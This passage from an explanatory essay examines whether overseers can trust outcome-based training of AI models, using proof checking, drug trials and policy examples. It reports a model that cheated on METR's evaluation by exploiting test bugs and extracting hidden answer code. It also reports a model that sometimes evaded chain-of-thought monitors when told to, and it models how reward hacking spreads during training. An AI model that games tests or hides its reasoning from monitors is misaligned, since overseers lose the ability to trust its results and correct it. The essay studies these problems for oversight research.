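The fourth condition matters most to overseers because its failure can be hard to see. As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained, its verdicts quickly became more accurate, but its ability to find the wrong step soon peaked and then declined. Someone who watched only the verdicts would have thought training was going well. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model had found a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong. They suggest stopping training when the verdicts no longer improve and the responses start to get shorter. This helped in their experiments but is not guaranteed to work.

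The third condition may also be harder to meet on advanced problems. Zheng and colleagues found wrong steps in about half of the correct-answer solutions to their hardest set, so a right answer there is weak evidence that the steps are right. The best checker from Fan and colleagues still scored 80.0 on that set, which is encouraging. But people could use reference solutions to label those steps, and nobody has shown that the same training works where people can't label the steps.

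### Why the scratchpad theorem still holds

Abbe and colleagues proved that final answers alone can't teach a transformer to use an unsupervised scratchpad on their cup game. This may seem to contradict the first theorem of Ran-Milo and colleagues, because both concern models that write their own steps and follow exact average gradients. The difference lies in what the model knows at the start and which examples it gets:

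| Result | Model at the start | Training examples | Learned from final answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup game theorem | Random weights | Full length only | No |
| Kim and Suzuki's experiment | Untrained, even attention | Full length only | No |
| Two-chain theorem, no short examples | Prefers moving forward | Long only | No |
| Two-chain theorem, short examples | Prefers moving forward | Some short | Yes |
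| Tsilivis and colleagues' parity experiment | Sometimes writes correct chains | Full length only | Yes |

The third row shows that a slight preference for the right step isn't enough by itself, and the last row shows that short examples aren't always necessary. In both successes, a noticeable share of the model's attempts already follow good steps to the end. A model that writes whole chains correctly 25% of the time meets this condition even on 50-bit problems, while one that only slightly prefers the right step meets it only on short problems. This is the coverage requirement from "Judging steps that the model proposes", applied to the model's own attempts.

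Abbe and colleagues also found that easier examples could help models with random starting weights. They trained a model without a scratchpad on an even mix of sizes 2 to 7 in the cycle task. It began to learn size 7 within 30,000 training iterations, after it had learned the smaller sizes. Without the smaller sizes, the model had still failed at size 7 after 100,000 iterations. They consider this consistent with their theory because the easier examples lower the globality degree of the mixture.

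They also tried giving the sizes in order of difficulty. This got the model to high accuracy on size 7 slightly sooner if it kept practising the smaller sizes. It was faster still if the model dropped each size after learning it, but then it forgot how to do the easier ones.

Premises 1 and 5 can therefore both be true. The separations show that some tasks are too hard to learn from only the final answers to randomly chosen full-size examples. They don't cover cases where the model starts with useful habits or the developer can choose easier examples.

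### What takes the place of a decomposition

In subset parity, an overseer who can't decompose the task can learn how from easy examples, provided she can choose them and get reliable answers. Suppose she doesn't know the hidden subset but has a machine that reports the correct parity for any input. She enters a string that is all zeros except for a 1 in position 9. If the machine reports "odd", position 9 belongs to the subset. After 64 such inputs, one for each position, she knows the entire subset and can write out every step.

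This doesn't work for every task, because an easier instance helps only if the steps that solve it also work on the hard one. Cryptographers design the best ciphers to withstand attackers who choose their own inputs, so easy questions about a cipher needn't reveal anything. Factorisation is a more natural example. It has plenty of easy instances, but a model could learn to factor 8,051 by trying every possible divisor in turn, and that method would take longer than the age of the universe on a number with hundreds of digits.

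An overseer who relies on outcome training for a superhuman task therefore still has to recognise which problems are easier versions of it and arrange them by difficulty without large gaps. With network security, she could begin with two computers and add more, but attacks on a large network may depend on interactions that small ones don't have. With long-range forecasting, she could start with next month's prices, but predicting those may have little in common with predicting the next 30 years. In both cases the harder task may need new kinds of step, which is also what limits transfer from step supervision.

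The model must also start with some competence. This is the easiest requirement for an overseer to meet, because pretraining provides the competence and she doesn't have to understand it. She can partly test for it by sampling many attempts and counting the successes. Problems with many possible answers make a much better test than yes-or-no questions, which a model with no useful steps will still get right half the time.

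The last requirement is a reliable check on answers. The researchers had correct answers in all of these experiments, and for the chains and parities they could compute those answers because they already knew the steps. On a superhuman task, the answers would have to come from somewhere else, such as a proof checker, a physical measurement or the final score of a game. Without such a source, the model will learn whatever steps get its answers approved (see "Whether overseers can rely on outcomes and on the steps found").

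## Whether overseers can rely on outcomes and on the steps found

The bank in the earlier loan example can train a model on its old loans, but it still has to decide whether to trust the model about today's applicant, whose loan won't fall due for years. Training needs correct answers to many old cases, but overseers usually have to judge the current case before anyone knows how it will turn out. If the applicants are similar, a good record on old loans is some evidence that the model will be right about new ones. There is much less evidence of this kind for a plan that nobody has tried before.

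Premise 5 could therefore be true even if people cannot oversee the result. Outcome training may make a model able to do a superhuman task, but overseeing the task depends on what people can find out. They need an outcome they can check and, if they also want to know how the model reached it, steps they can read.

### A proof, a drug and a policy plan

Some mathematicians write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from the ones before it. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, and people can run it before they rely on the theorem. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because if it leaves out a condition, the checker may accept a proof of a different theorem.

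A formal proof is an unusual outcome because it consists of steps. A developer who rewards accepted proofs therefore also rewards the validity of every step. The checker doesn't need to measure progress toward the theorem, because the theorem is the proof's last line.

Suppose instead that a model designs a drug to prevent strokes, and the drug causes liver failure in one patient out of 10,000. If 3,000 patients take it in a trial, there is about a 74% chance that none of them will have liver failure. If the damage takes ten years to appear, a one-year trial will miss it however many patients take part. Researchers can eventually settle the question with enough time and a good comparison group, but training on the true outcome would be too slow. GRPO with eight attempts per problem would need eight drugs, eight trials and a ten-year wait before its first update. A developer would probably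 reward a quicker measure, such as lower blood pressure, and the model would learn to lower blood pressure whether or not this prevented strokes.

Waiting may not help with a policy plan either. Suppose a government adopts a model's plan to shorten hospital waiting lists, and the lists get shorter. They would also get shorter if the plan made it harder to see the doctors who refer patients to hospital. People who never join a list don't appear in the figures, so the harm could stay hidden for good. The government could try the plan in a few regions first, but it could then compare regions only on the things someone had thought to measure. An overseer needs some understanding of how the plan works to think of counting patients who were never referred, and outcome supervision was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary.

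### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematics is the most favourable of these cases, but even there formal checking can be partial. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had tested on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

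OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the main argument of one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

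Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this is not an error rate, because nobody had thoroughly checked all the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The three withdrawn manuscripts failed for the same reason, so they were not independent evidence about the model's reliability.

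Without a formal proof, an expert has to spend time checking the work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and Infobae reports that only one had a Lean proof. Some manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. But Hector Pasten, who works in Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

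Experts and developers can also be confident and wrong. In February, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review. Digital Watch reports in *OpenAI model revises proof claim* that OpenAI had been confident about one attempt that later turned out to be incorrect.

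In late October, OpenAI announced a much longer proof, 1,147 pages on the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It did not release the text. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and first "would like to be convinced that it is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. For everyone outside the committee, this outcome is no easier to check than the policy plan, even though it is mathematical.

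As Techno-Science points out, a Lean proof can't establish that a result is new or that the question was important. Judging these still requires people who know the field, but they can judge a finished theorem without knowing how to find its proof.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Most tasks have no equivalent of Lean, so developers write tests. A test is a substitute for the outcome, and a model can sometimes pass one without doing the task. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

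METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

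| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same evaluation. The difference depends on how the model got its results, which no one could tell from the final scores alone. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The usual rule also covers only the cheating that METR detected, so any cheating it missed would have counted as success.

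METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but advises against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

Cheating matters even more when test results provide the training reward. Suppose that a model cheats in 5% of its attempts. Cheating passes the test 80% of the time and honest work passes 20% of the time. The developer trains the model to imitate whatever passed, as in the simple method from the previous section:

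| Rounds of training | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass by honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 23% | 19% |
| 1 | 17% | 30% | 17% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 11% |
| 3 | 77% | 66% | 5% |

Someone who watched only the pass rate would see it almost triple, even as the share of attempts in which the model did the task fell by about three-quarters. A developer who detects the cheating can withhold the reward, but that means judging how the model passed as well as whether it passed, which is more than outcome supervision.

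### What a reward for answers leaves open

Even an honest success says little about what the steps will look like. To multiply 17 by 24, a model could write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". It could split the other number and add 240 to 168, or it could just write "340, 68, 408". If the answer is right, each version gets the same reward. For a question x, the model's average reward is

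Σ_z P(z | x) × P(right answer | x, z)

where z stands for each chain of thought that the model might write. The formula contains nothing about whether a person could follow z. Outcome training therefore gives the model no direct reason to write clearly. It doesn't give the model a reason to stop writing clearly either, unless clarity gets in the way of something the developer rewards. A penalty for long answers would be one example, because it favours the version without explanations.

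When outcome-trained models do write readable steps, it is probably largely because they were pretrained on text that people wrote for each other. Nobody can be sure that this effect will last through much longer training, particularly on tasks where human explanations are of little use.

Readable steps may also be unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect the computation that produced the answer. A developer might accept this, leave the model's working unconstrained and ask for a clear explanation afterwards. OpenAI's work in mathematics shows a difficulty with this approach. In September 2026, the company announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17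 to formalise and verify it. Seven weeks later, mathematicians were still trying to follow the working.

Readers had a written paper as well as a Lean proof, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two don't match. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. In another part of the proof, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

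A simpler example from the same paper shows how this can happen. A user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When the user asked for the same argument in Lean, the model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, which is sound, but the written proof is still wrong.

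Bastounis and colleagues explain this as a loop in which an AI system revises its Lean code until the checker accepts it. The checker tests whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it preserves the original reasoning. This is outcome supervision applied to translation, so the system can change the steps. If the written proof contains a fatal mistake, the system must change them to succeed.

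Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is incorrect. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen told reporters that he thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The difference therefore doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma in other work can't rely on the Lean proof for it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem, but that is a worst-case result about all possible texts. People can still compare one paper with its code, although the researchers describe this as delicate and very time-consuming.

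### How readable the chains have stayed

The evidence from real models is mixed. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a model trained on outcome rewards without first imitating worked solutions, often wrote chains of thought that were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the chains more readable but slightly reduced performance.

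Other evidence was more encouraging. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has found that monitoring chains of thought helps its researchers reduce misbehaviour. Gizmodo also reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling the method valuable but "fragile". Before it released Astra, OpenAI had also reported that reasoning models have difficulty controlling their chains of thought. This helps overseers, because such models will have trouble keeping anything out of what they write there.

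METR found GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring for a similar reason. The model's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly obvious, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR partly credited OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought, since penalising a model for what it writes there can train it to hide its intentions. But METR warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

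On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it for most output lengths.

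OpenAI also gives reasons not to overreact. Its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and it saw no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Astra respected security boundaries better than its predecessor did, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, the system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, describes tests in which nobody pushed the model to evade monitoring, and its standard evaluations show a decrease.

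A drop in flags is hard to interpret when monitorability has also fallen. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of its attempts and a monitor catches 80% of those, with no false alarms, so it flags 8% of all attempts. If the monitor's catch rate fell to 40%, the flags would halve with no change in behaviour, and the chance that an unflagged attempt involved misbehaviour would rise from about 2% to about 6%. OpenAI's statement does not show that this happened with Astra, and actions such as deleting a file are visible whatever the model writes. But METR had warned about this ambiguity in June.

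It is also unclear how much of the change came from outcome training. Astra differs from its predecessor in other ways, reportedly including a looped transformer design, which passes information through the same layers several times. To isolate the effect of outcome training, researchers would need to compare versions of a model that differed only in that training. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the looped design further, until people could not read a model's reasoning steps at all.

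If developers leave the chain ungraded, nothing in training keeps it readable. But grading it brings back step judgement, with all its demands on the judge, and the model may learn to write steps that please the grader. Rewarding only the form of the chain, as DeepSeek did with language, may be a reasonable compromise, though a chain in perfect English can still leave out the real reason for an answer.

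Overseers can still learn something important when a model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat, but they learn much less when it writes nothing suspicious, especially if the model can control what it writes.

### What each route requires of the overseer

Outcome training requires overseers to know the least about how to do the task, but it relies the most on the final check. The other approaches require overseers to know more beforehand or judge more along the way. In MONA, a form of step judgement, the overseer has to foresee where a step leads. Debate is grouped here with delegated decomposition.

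| Route | What the overseer must know beforehand | What the overseer must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Known decomposition | The outline, in steps small enough for the learner, and a source of correct step results that follow one consistent method | That the steps add up to the right answer |
| Step judgement | Enough about the task to recognise a promising approach | Whether each step is valid and whether it makes progress |
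| Delegated decomposition | What a complete answer would have to cover | The smallest pieces, whether they cover the whole task, and whether the conclusion would survive a few errors in them |
| Transfer from easier tasks | How to demonstrate or judge the easier tasks | Whether the harder task needs a new kind of step, and a sample of the model's work on it |
| Outcome training | Which problems are easier versions of the task, unless the model already succeeds often enough on the full task | Whether the final result is right and whether the model reached it by permitted means; to learn how it did so, also whether its steps are readable and faithful |
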